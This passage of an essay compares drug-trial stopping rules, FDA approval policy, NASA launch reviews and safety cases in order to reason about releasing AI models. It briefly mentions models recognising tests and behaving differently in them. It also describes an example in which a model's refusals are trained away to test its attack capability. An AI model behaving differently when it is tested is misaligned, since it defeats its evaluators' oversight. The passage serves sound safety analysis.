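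A data and safety monitoring board usually examines the interim results. Its members come from outside the trial and advise the sponsor whether to continue. Ciolino and colleagues insist that the board treat the boundaries as guidelines and weigh them with everything else it knows, such as side effects. The plan thus limits what the researchers can do with a lucky result but leaves the board enough discretion to respond to a surprise.

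### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

Critics of early stopping object that a trial is most likely to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is. The size of the exaggeration depends on the stopping boundary. Suppose a trial is large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's true effect with a single analysis at the end. Under Pocock's boundary, it can stop at the first of five looks only if the drug appears at least 1.9 times as effective as it is, which happens about 12 per cent of the time. Under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, the drug must appear at least 3.6 times as effective, which happens in about one trial in 2,000.

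Strict early thresholds are therefore one reply to the objection. Another is that trials which continue past an early look tend to be those where chance made the drug look weak, so they err slightly in the other direction. This helps offset the error across trials as a group, but it doesn't help a doctor who has only the result of one that stopped early. Statisticians can also adjust the estimate downwards to allow for the early stop.

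Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots after a stroke. The researchers had planned for 690 patients but stopped after the first 174 had completed follow-up, when the p-value was 0.004, below the threshold of 0.0125. The procedure had multiplied the odds of a better outcome by 2.24. When the researchers added the 47 other patients already enrolled, the figure was 2.28, which is reassuring, although 47 is a small number of patients. An O'Brien–Fleming rule would have required a p-value of about 0.0001 at that stage, so the trial would have continued. Stopping early also leaves less evidence about rare harms.

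### One trial or two

In 1962, Congress required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that their drugs work, which the FDA took to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. Since 1997, the law has also allowed one such trial with confirmatory evidence, for example from laboratory work or a related disease.

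In February 2026, two senior FDA officials made one pivotal trial the default for drug approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) acknowledge the statistical case for two trials, since a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. (The usual 5 per cent error rate covers mistakes in both directions, and only half of them favour the drug.) They argue that researchers now understand much better how a drug works before they test it, and that a second trial costs $30 million to $150 million and may take years.

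How strong this argument is depends on how many of the drugs that reach a final trial work. If one in ten does, and each trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time, then 20 per cent of the drugs that pass one trial are useless, but only 0.7 per cent of those that pass two. If nine in ten work, only 0.3 per cent of the drugs that pass one trial are useless. Good biological evidence can therefore replace a second trial, provided it separates drugs that work from drugs that don't. Requiring a second trial also rejects more working drugs, since only 81 per cent would pass both.

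Prasad and Makary also point out that two, three or even four trials can mislead if they all compare the drug with a poor alternative. Repeated rounds of review can mislead in the same way if they share a blind spot. Prasad and Makary say the FDA will still ask for more studies when a drug's mechanism is unclear, or when the trial measures only a short-term or indirect outcome or has some other weakness.

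The new one-trial default partly reflects what the FDA was already doing. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. The agency also loosened its approach in November 2025, when it introduced a "plausible mechanism" pathway for therapies tailored to individual patients with rare diseases. Draft guidance on the pathway followed in February (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). In June, the FDA revised its draft guidance on substantial evidence to match the one-trial default (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

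Critics have questioned how consistently the FDA will apply the policy. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes an objection that the policy conflicts with recent FDA decisions to reject drugs for lack of further evidence. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials also raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. A standard of evidence encourages companies to invest in testing only if they can predict what the standard will be when they apply.

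### The review clock

Since 1992, companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and the agency has promised to decide by a target date. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the agency aims to make 90 per cent of decisions within ten months, or within six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

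The deadline doesn't oblige the FDA to approve anything. If the evidence falls short, the agency can tell the company what is missing, such as another trial, and start a new review when the company responds. It can also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, but it doesn't have to follow their recommendations. In a survey reported in *A Letter to FDA Commissioner Marty Makary*, some company chief executives said that missed deadlines and cancelled meetings, including advisory committee meetings, had become common.

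Deadlines nevertheless affected the timing of FDA approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) found that under the six-month target, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the targets were introduced. Once a deadline has passed, the drug no longer counts towards the agency's record, so the agency has less reason to hurry.

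In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied whether this haste let dangerous drugs through by comparing later safety problems in drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with those in drugs it approved at other times. The FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers and pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter corrected the mistakes but stood by the conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures for 1993 to 2005. The 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem, such as one that led to a boxed warning (the most serious kind on a drug's label), compared with 5 per cent for the other drugs.

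The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this study also contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA official had earlier said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and perhaps unusual comparison group.

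Later studies disagreed on whether drugs approved near a deadline have more safety problems. FDA researchers examined more than 200 drugs and found that those approved closer to the deadline were no more likely to receive boxed warnings or be withdrawn, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation. But *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that another team, which also counted official safety communications, found more problems among drugs approved near a deadline. Severe problems are so rare that a few disputed cases can change the result, and the FDA researchers' sample had only 11 withdrawals.

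Cohen and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by comparing drugs approved at different times of year. Regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, although no formal target falls then. Those drugs later have about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects, and they are no more novel than other drugs. Cohen and colleagues conclude that reviewers rush to finish pending work before the year ends. The American estimate is only borderline significant once they compare drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, and the number of reports depends on how widely a drug is used as well as how dangerous it is. They also could not measure what patients gained from faster approval. Still, their suggested remedy would take little effort. A regulator could hold drugs approved in a year-end rush and review them once more in January.

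### Setting the error rate by the severity of the disease

The FDA has traditionally accepted about the same chance of approving a useless drug, usually 2.5 per cent, for every disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015, later published with Isakov), Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated what rate would do patients the least harm. They estimated the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting an effective one, using figures on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy, the least harmful rate was 27.9 per cent. For less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer, the customary rate was too lenient.

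A simplified version shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose that half of all candidate drugs work, and that a trial detects a working drug 80 per cent of the time at the customary threshold. Let R be the harm from approving a useless drug divided by the harm from rejecting an effective one. Total harm is lowest when the trial requires a z of at least

1.4 + ln(R)/2.8.

| R | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of rejecting an effective one |
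|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 60% |

The customary rate is therefore about right if approving a useless drug is five times as harmful as rejecting an effective one. For a disease that will soon kill the patient, rejecting an effective drug may be the more harmful error.

A post on the website of the medical journal BMJ calls a looser threshold for pancreatic cancer a bad idea. One serious problem is that, if only one candidate in ten works, about 72 per cent of the drugs approved at a 27.9 per cent threshold would be useless, and doctors would have trouble telling which ones. The calculation also depends on how much harm a useless drug does, including its side effects and the loss of any better treatment that patients give up to take it. These objections affect the exact figure more than the principle that the tolerated error should depend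 on how much harm each mistake does.

### Harms that trials cannot see

Even a perfectly run trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose 3,000 people, a realistic number, take a drug before approval. If none of them suffers a particular harm, then by the rule of three that harm probably affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people.

| How often the drug causes the harm | Chance of at least one case in 3,000 patients | Chance of at least three | Cases per million users |
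|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 58% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 0.4% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | under 0.001% | 10 |

Three cases matter because doctors may dismiss a single one as coincidence. Harms that are common anyway are even harder to detect. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who have a heart attack from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Researchers would expect 36 heart attacks among 3,000 treated patients and 30 among 3,000 others, but chance alone typically shifts that difference of six by about eight. A trial would need roughly 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Among a million users, the drug would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks.

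Lasser, Allen and colleagues point out in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* that trials also study selected patients for limited periods. A harm that takes five years to develop, or that mainly affects people too ill to join the trial, will not appear however many patients take part. The one-trial default could let more harms go unnoticed. Prasad and Makary defend it mainly as a way to judge whether drugs work, but if dropping the second trial halves the number of patients, a harm could be twice as common and still go unseen.

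The FDA therefore keeps looking for safety problems after it approves a drug. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions to a national database, and the agency can respond by warning the public, changing the label or withdrawing the drug. Brennan describes a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32 per cent had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

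This monitoring is slow and incomplete. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of adverse reactions reach the database. If so, the 100 cases in the table's third row would produce fewer than ten reports, from doctors who may never have seen another case. The database also doesn't record how many people took each drug without trouble. It can reveal an illness that almost nobody gets otherwise, but it is much worse at revealing a small increase in heart attacks.

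### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers could adopt several of these practices with little change. Before a review, they could decide how often to look at the results and what would justify stopping. They could give the interim findings to people with no stake in the launch, and wait a few weeks before acting on any approval that comes just before a launch date or the end of a quarter.

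The statistics of drug trials apply less well to AI. A drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, so a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 will affect about the same proportion of similar patients after approval. AI failure rates lack this stability, because models may recognise tests and behave differently in them, and attackers seek out rare failures.

Most of a drug's harm falls on the patients who take it, who also stand to benefit, so accepting a high error rate can make sense for pancreatic cancer. An AI system may harm people who never used it, which raises R. At an R of 100, the best threshold is very strict, but with the same amount of evidence it would reject 60 per cent of sound systems. A developer facing such stakes needs much more evidence as well as a stricter threshold.

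The greatest difference is what happens after approval. The FDA can accept evidence from a few thousand patients, and now often from a single trial, partly because it can keep monitoring the drug and reverse its decision. Prasad and Makary announced their policy alongside a plan to collect more data on drugs already in use. A developer that hosts its model can do much the same, but one that publishes the weights has to find the rare harms before release.

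## How do space launch reviews close open objections?

NASA, the US space agency, often has to approve a crewed flight after only one or two test flights, while a drug regulator can wait for results from thousands of patients. Nobody can call a rocket back after lift-off, either. NASA therefore relies less on statistics. In a flight readiness review, its managers go through the known problems one by one and decide whether the crew can fly despite them.

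### From the engineers to the final go

NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) describes the review procedure for flights that take astronauts to the International Space Station in Boeing or SpaceX capsules. The company first certifies that its spacecraft, rocket and staff are ready. NASA's offices check the evidence, and each signs for its part of the work. Two reviews follow. The manager of NASA's commercial crew programme chairs the first, and the head of space operations chairs the second. The second review's board includes NASA's chief engineer, chief safety officer and chief medical officer, the directors of three NASA centres, and the company's manager.

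At the end of each review, the chair polls the members and then decides. Approval at the second review allows the countdown to go ahead. Shortly before launch, the company and NASA's programme managers meet again and jointly give the final go. The company runs the countdown, but NASA must approve any risk to the crew beyond what the second review accepted. NASA reviews the return journey in the same way.

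Routine tasks scheduled for after the review can stay open. If any other unfinished work prevents an office from signing, the office must file an exception that describes the work, the risk to the flight and the expected completion date. Every exception must be closed before the flight, which happens when someone finishes the work or the chair accepts the risk.

A member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. NASA used to call this a dissenting opinion. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* define it as a disagreement that a person considers important enough for higher management to review. Anyone in the programme can raise one. The chair and a representative of the dissenter's organisation then present the agreed facts and both positions to the next level of management. The decision-maker at that level may accept the risk and proceed, but must record the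 dissent. The dissenter can appeal all the way to the Administrator, NASA's head.

At NASA, engineers, safety specialists and doctors have a chain of command separate from that of a project's managers. If they disagree with the managers, the dispute goes to the next level up in both chains (NASA, *Technical Authority FAQs*). The agenda for the last shuttle flight's readiness review has a slot for dissenting opinions just before the certificate of readiness (Murphy, 2011, *STS-135 SSP Flight Readiness Review*).

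A launch review ends when every open item has an answer and the responsible official has signed. One weakness of this rule is that "closed" can mean either that a faulty valve was repaired or that somebody agreed to fly with it as it is. Another is that managers accept risks one at a time. If they accept 20 independent risks of 1 in 1,000 each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 2 per cent.

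The rule can hold up a launch. *Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes a valve on the shuttle Endeavour that an X-ray in December 2008 showed had a damaged plug, the part that regulates its flow. Another shuttle with the same kind of valve was due to fly in February. The review board met that month and did not approve the flight. The shuttle launched in March, after more tests and another review.

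### Challenger and the burden of proof

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where the seals let hot gas through.

NASA had known about the weakness for years. It had classified the rubber O-rings in these joints as parts without a backup, whose failure could kill the crew. After one flight came back with a damaged O-ring, NASA imposed a launch constraint in July 1985, which required it to deal with the problem before the next flight. Booster project manager Lawrence Mulloy waived the constraint six times in a row. Although Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-rings, the Presidential Commission found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's flight knew of neither the constraint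 nor the waivers, and that several inches of review papers did not mention the problem.

The formal review took place on 15 January. On the afternoon before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol advised against launching below that. NASA managers challenged this advice in a teleconference. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the advice, although some of their engineers still objected. Engineers later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when reviews normally required a contractor to prove readiness. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA project manager on the teleconference, had told the director of his NASA centre about Thiokol's concerns but decided not to tell the shuttle programme's managers.

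The full record of earlier flights gave good reason to fear the cold, though it could not prove that the joint would fail. Damage had occurred on a warm day as well as on the coldest one, so comparing only the damaged flights showed no clear effect of temperature. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage and found that O-rings had suffered on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the seven damaged ones less than 1 per cent of the time. This figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the Commission drew its dividing line after seeing the results.

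Nobody could tell from the flight record how likely a disaster was at 26°F, because no shuttle had flown within 25 degrees of that. This uncertainty helped whichever side did not have to prove its case. The launch should have waited, because a short delay would do little harm. If losing the shuttle and its crew was 1,000 times as bad as a delay until warmer weather, waiting was right provided the cold added more than 1 in 1,000 to the probability of disaster. The engineers could make a strong case that it did.

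The 24 successful flights before Challenger were also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, they ruled out only a failure rate above about 12 per cent, and none had tested the joint in such cold.

### Columbia and the foam that always fell

Seventeen years later, foam from the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank hit its left wing during launch. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died.

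NASA's requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that struck Columbia the following January. Managers asked for a study of the cause but did not class the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required a more formal answer before the next launch. The next readiness review accepted that the foam posed no new danger, and the study was not due until after Columbia's flight.

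NASA was also trying to launch a major part of the space station by 19 February 2004. If managers had treated the foam as a threat to the crew, they might have had to stop flying until engineers fixed it. The Board concluded that pressure to meet the date influenced decisions about the foam.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Board found that here too, engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe. They needed the pictures to do that, but managers saw no need for pictures without proof of danger. Reviewers should not have to prove an objection before getting a test they need to support it.

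If a problem recurs without causing an accident, that is some evidence that it is safe, but only under conditions like those on earlier flights. Small pieces of foam hitting tough parts of the shuttle gave little evidence of what a large piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

### Flying over two objections

In 2006, NASA's chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of its tank. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, O'Connor voted "no go" partly to make sure the decision reached the Administrator, Michael Griffin. After two days of discussion, Griffin and other senior officials decided to fly. One of Griffin's reasons was that the crew could wait for rescue on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

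Scolese said everyone had been free to speak, and an official at a briefing transcribed by SpaceRef called the discussions unusually open. Discovery's safe return does not show that O'Connor and Scolese were wrong, since a flight with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster returns safely 98 per cent of the time. But Griffin, unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, knew what the objections were.

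### Bringing Starliner home empty

Boeing's Starliner capsule took its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. Several thrusters failed during the approach. *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released* says NASA had planned a mission of eight to 14 days but kept the capsule in space for 93 because of problems with its propulsion.

Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring the crew home, but NASA's experts could not agree on how its thrusters would behave. In August, NASA announced that this uncertainty did not meet its safety requirements for a crewed flight. Starliner landed safely without a crew in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

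This time, those who wanted to put people on board had to make the case that it was safe. NASA could apply that standard because it had another way to bring the astronauts home. It lost several months and two seats on the SpaceX flight, but avoided a risk it could not estimate. The safe landing does not show that this caution was a mistake, just as Discovery's safe return did not show that the decision to fly was right.

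The decision to launch looks much worse in light of the investigation NASA released in February 2026. According to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*, the investigation was complete in November 2025. NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes the Challenger and Columbia accidents. In findings quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*, investigators blamed leadership and culture as well as faulty hardware and gaps in the testing meant to qualify it for flight.

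Starliner had also had trouble on its earlier uncrewed flights. In a statement reproduced in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026), Administrator Jared Isaacman pointed out that Boeing built the capsule but NASA accepted it and launched the astronauts. Particle.news' *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap* summarises Isaacman as saying that NASA's wish to keep two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering decisions. Such a wish can distort a review much as a launch date can.

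NASA and Boeing still plan further crewed Starliner missions and will certify a new rocket, according to a September announcement (Dodson, 2026, *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans*). They will first fly the capsule without a crew to test the upgrades ordered after the 2024 mission (CBS News, 2026, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight*). The capsule is fully assembled and due to carry cargo to the space station in January 2027 (Emily B, 2026, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*). NASA does not know when it will certify Starliner for regular crewed flights (Wall, 2026, *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*).

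### Artemis II and a heat shield with a known flaw

NASA faced a harder choice over Artemis II, the mission that took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Their capsule, Orion, had a heat shield that chars as it protects the crew during re-entry. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022, charred material had broken off in more than 100 places. Officials quoted in Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* said that astronauts on that flight would have had no problems. That gave some reason for confidence, but shuttle managers had also been reassured by flights that survived damage.

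NASA did not rely on the safe landing alone. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found that engineers were considering a new design or a different path through the atmosphere. It also reported unexpected melting around the bolts that hold the capsule to its service module. NASA responded by making small design changes and adding insulation.

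In December 2024, NASA announced that the heat shield material was not porous enough, so gas had built up inside and cracked it. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that engineers reproduced the heat of re-entry in laboratories, examined pieces of the returned shield, and found that its more porous parts had not lost material in the same way. But NASA did not test the explanation by sending another empty capsule through re-entry.

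NASA decided to keep the heat shield already fitted to Artemis II and bring the capsule in more steeply, so that it would spend less time in the conditions that caused the cracking. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the problem well enough to fly a crew. In January 2026, Isaacman invited Camarda and other outside experts to question NASA's engineers. Camarda remained opposed, while Danny Olivas, another former astronaut who had had doubts, came to support the flight. Both men had left NASA and could not use the formal dissent procedure open to employees, so the exchange depended on Isaacman's willingness to hold it.

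The capsule splashed down on 10 April, 2.9 miles from its target, according to NASA. Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026) reports that NASA's independent safety panel heard of about nine places where material had broken off the heat shield. In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected.

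The safe return by itself is weak evidence that the risk was low. If a reviewer had thought the chance of disaster equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, one safe flight would lower the probability of the 1 in 10 figure only from 50 to 47 per cent. The condition of the shield is much better evidence, because NASA's explanation predicted less damage on the steeper path and inspectors found less. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show whether NASA had enough evidence before launch to risk four lives on it.

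Ars Technica reports that the solution, a steeper path, cut the distance Orion could fly after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, leaving less room to avoid bad weather at the landing site. NASA plans to use a more porous material from Artemis III onwards, which should restore most of that range.

### Who has to prove what, and by when

These cases support putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to take an irreversible step, at least when waiting has few drawbacks. The burden cannot be unlimited, because nobody could prove that a spacecraft or an AI model has no fatal flaw. A critic should have to give a specific reason for concern, and the organisation should then have to show that it has dealt with it or that the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, if a week of testing could settle whether an attack would work on the final version of an AI model, the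 developer should not publish the model's weights merely because nobody has shown that it would.

The case for recording dissent is more modest. If written objections had been required to go to the top, the officials who approved Challenger's launch would have known what Thiokol's engineers feared. They might still have launched, and a safe flight in 2006 doesn't show that the procedure improves decisions. A record is still useful because later reviewers can check whether the fear was justified, even if nothing went wrong. The experiments on dissent suggest that a procedure like this works best for people who really disagree.

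A launch date is most dangerous when it influences how managers classify a problem, as it did with Columbia's foam. An organisation can reduce this risk by defining a serious finding before it sets the date, and by having someone who isn't responsible for the schedule classify problems. Dates can also be useful because they force people to settle questions they could otherwise argue about indefinitely. NASA has moved launch dates when a problem justified it.

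Investigators study disasters in far more detail than uneventful flights, so warnings can look more predictive than they were. The shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, both times after engineers had raised concerns. If equally serious concerns had also preceded 20 of the 133 safe flights, a concern would have meant a 9 per cent chance of disaster. That would be ample reason to investigate, but far from proof that the critics were right. To find the true figure, someone would have to count the objections in the records of the safe flights.

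## When is a safety case finished?

NASA's launch reviews work through a list of known problems. A safety case joins all the evidence into one argument that the system is safe, so critics can attack the reasoning as well as the facts. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other fields such as carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now include them in their safety policies.

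### From claim to evidence

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is good at programming. The main worry is that criminals with little skill could use it to break into hospital networks. The top claim of the safety case is that publishing the weights will not enable them to do so. Two sub-claims support it:

- The model cannot carry out such an attack by itself. The evidence is that it failed in all 40 attempts on a simulated hospital network.
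- The model cannot teach a novice to carry one out. The evidence is that 30 novices who used it did no better than 30 who had only a search engine.

Inferences connect these parts. One leads from 40 failures to a general inability. Another leads from the two sub-claims to the top claim, and rests on the assumption that a criminal can use the model only as an attacker or a teacher.

Critics look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt some part of the case. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to a claim, such as a researcher getting the model to break into a real network. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because the testers used an earlier version of the model. An undercutting defeater describes how the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is sound. For example,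 a skilled criminal might use the model to build a break-in program and sell it to novices, who would never need to use the model themselves.

### One doubt answered, one left open

Suppose a critic reads the test logs and finds that the model refused to cooperate in 22 of the 40 attempts. Those refusals show only that it was unwilling, and anyone who has the weights can train them away. So the developer trains a copy that never refuses and repeats the 40 attempts. All of them fail again, because the copy loses track of its plan after a few steps. The critic asks whether the retraining damaged the copy's abilities, and the developer shows that it scores as well as the original on programming tests.

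That answers the defeater, but the sub-claim now needs more careful wording. By the rule of three, 40 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 7 per cent, so they cannot show that the model never succeeds.

Another critic objects that criminals could train the model on records of successful break-ins, or connect it to better tools that appear next year. The developer trains the model this way for two weeks, and it still fails. But criminals will have years, and nobody can test the model with tools that don't exist yet. The developer could narrow the top claim to attackers who spend less than $50,000 in the first year. The evidence would then support the claim, but that wouldn't be enough to justify publishing the weights, because publication is permanent. The defeater remains open unless the developer keeps the model on its own computers or someone with the authority to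 accept the risk does so.

### How many doubts are left?

Critics can always think of another doubt, so the developer needs some test of whether the case is complete. In eliminative argumentation, Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence in a claim by counting the known doubts that evidence or argument has removed. In their example, the claim is that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the keypad and found no ambiguity, and logs showed no mistakes by users. Of six specific doubts about this evidence, four are treated as removed, including the doubt that the experts had reviewed an outdated design. The other two are whether the users in the logs were typical and whether they used the device in typical conditions. Confidence in the claim is therefore "4 out of 6", which Goodenough and colleagues stress is neither a fraction nor a probability. Critics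 stop questioning a point once it is so obvious that no further doubt is credible.

A developer can easily manipulate such a count. Adding 20 trivial doubts and answering them all turns 4 out of 6 into 24 out of 26. The count also ignores how much each doubt matters. If the hospital case lists eight doubts and the developer has removed seven, the case sounds nearly finished, but the eighth alone could make publication a mistake. Goodenough and colleagues care more about the list of remaining doubts than about the count.

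*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires a safety case to give "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. It also calls for mostly deductive reasoning, so that the top claim must be true if the sub-claims are, and for the finished case to record the defeaters it has answered. Under this standard, the hospital case is unfinished, because a retrained copy that broke into a network would reverse the decision to publish. A missing log from one of the 40 attempts need not delay publication.

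This standard is weak if the developer decides which doubts are "credible", because it can dismiss the awkward ones. A team that imagines fewer doubts will also finish sooner. One remedy is to have outsiders write a counter-case, the best argument they can make that the system is unsafe. Assurance 2.0 may also be unable to put a probability on the top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI mainly to compare confidence in different parts of a case. It cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

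British safety law requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. In Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a coal mine, the court interpreted this to mean that the owner must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Regulators also treat some risks as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce them.

Suppose a longer study of retraining would cost the developer $1 million. The developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that publication leads to an attack costing $500 million, and the study has an even chance of revealing the danger in time, so it would save $250,000 on average. The study fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a cost four times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate, and the law sets no fixed ratio. If the limit were ten times the benefit, the developer would have to run the study,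 and the earlier four-round review would last for seven clean rounds.

A developer can manipulate this test by slightly changing the assumed chance of an attack, which can make any precaution look too expensive. It can also count lost sales as a cost of delay when it caused those losses itself by announcing a launch date. Or it can leave out a cheap precaution, such as continuing to host the model.

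For an irreversible release, Assurance 2.0 gives the most useful minimum standard, because a case with a doubt that could reverse the decision is not ready, however much the developer has spent on it. The gross disproportion test is better for deciding whether to reduce the remaining risk. The count of doubts is useful mainly as a record that outsiders can check.

### When the argument itself is wrong

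Even a case with no open doubts may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

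AI safety cases involve less extreme numbers, but their arguments are probably more likely to be wrong. Suppose a case estimates the risk at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 5 per cent chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The possible flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in 2,000, or 50 times the case's estimate. Further tests might cut that estimate to 1 in a million, but the total risk would hardly change. Critics who halved the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total risk.

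Ord and colleagues use the safety report for a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, to show that such flaws occur in careful work. Physicists had calculated that the chance that it would produce a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. The accelerator had been running for five years when two other researchers found an actual flaw. The report had relied partly on the fact that the Earth has survived similar collisions in nature, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. The corrected calculation still gave a tiny risk, but the experts had not known that when they switched the machine on.

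One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could equally mean the risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The correction hardly matters for a risk of 10 per cent. A more practical difficulty is that the result depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is if the argument fails, which nobody knows.

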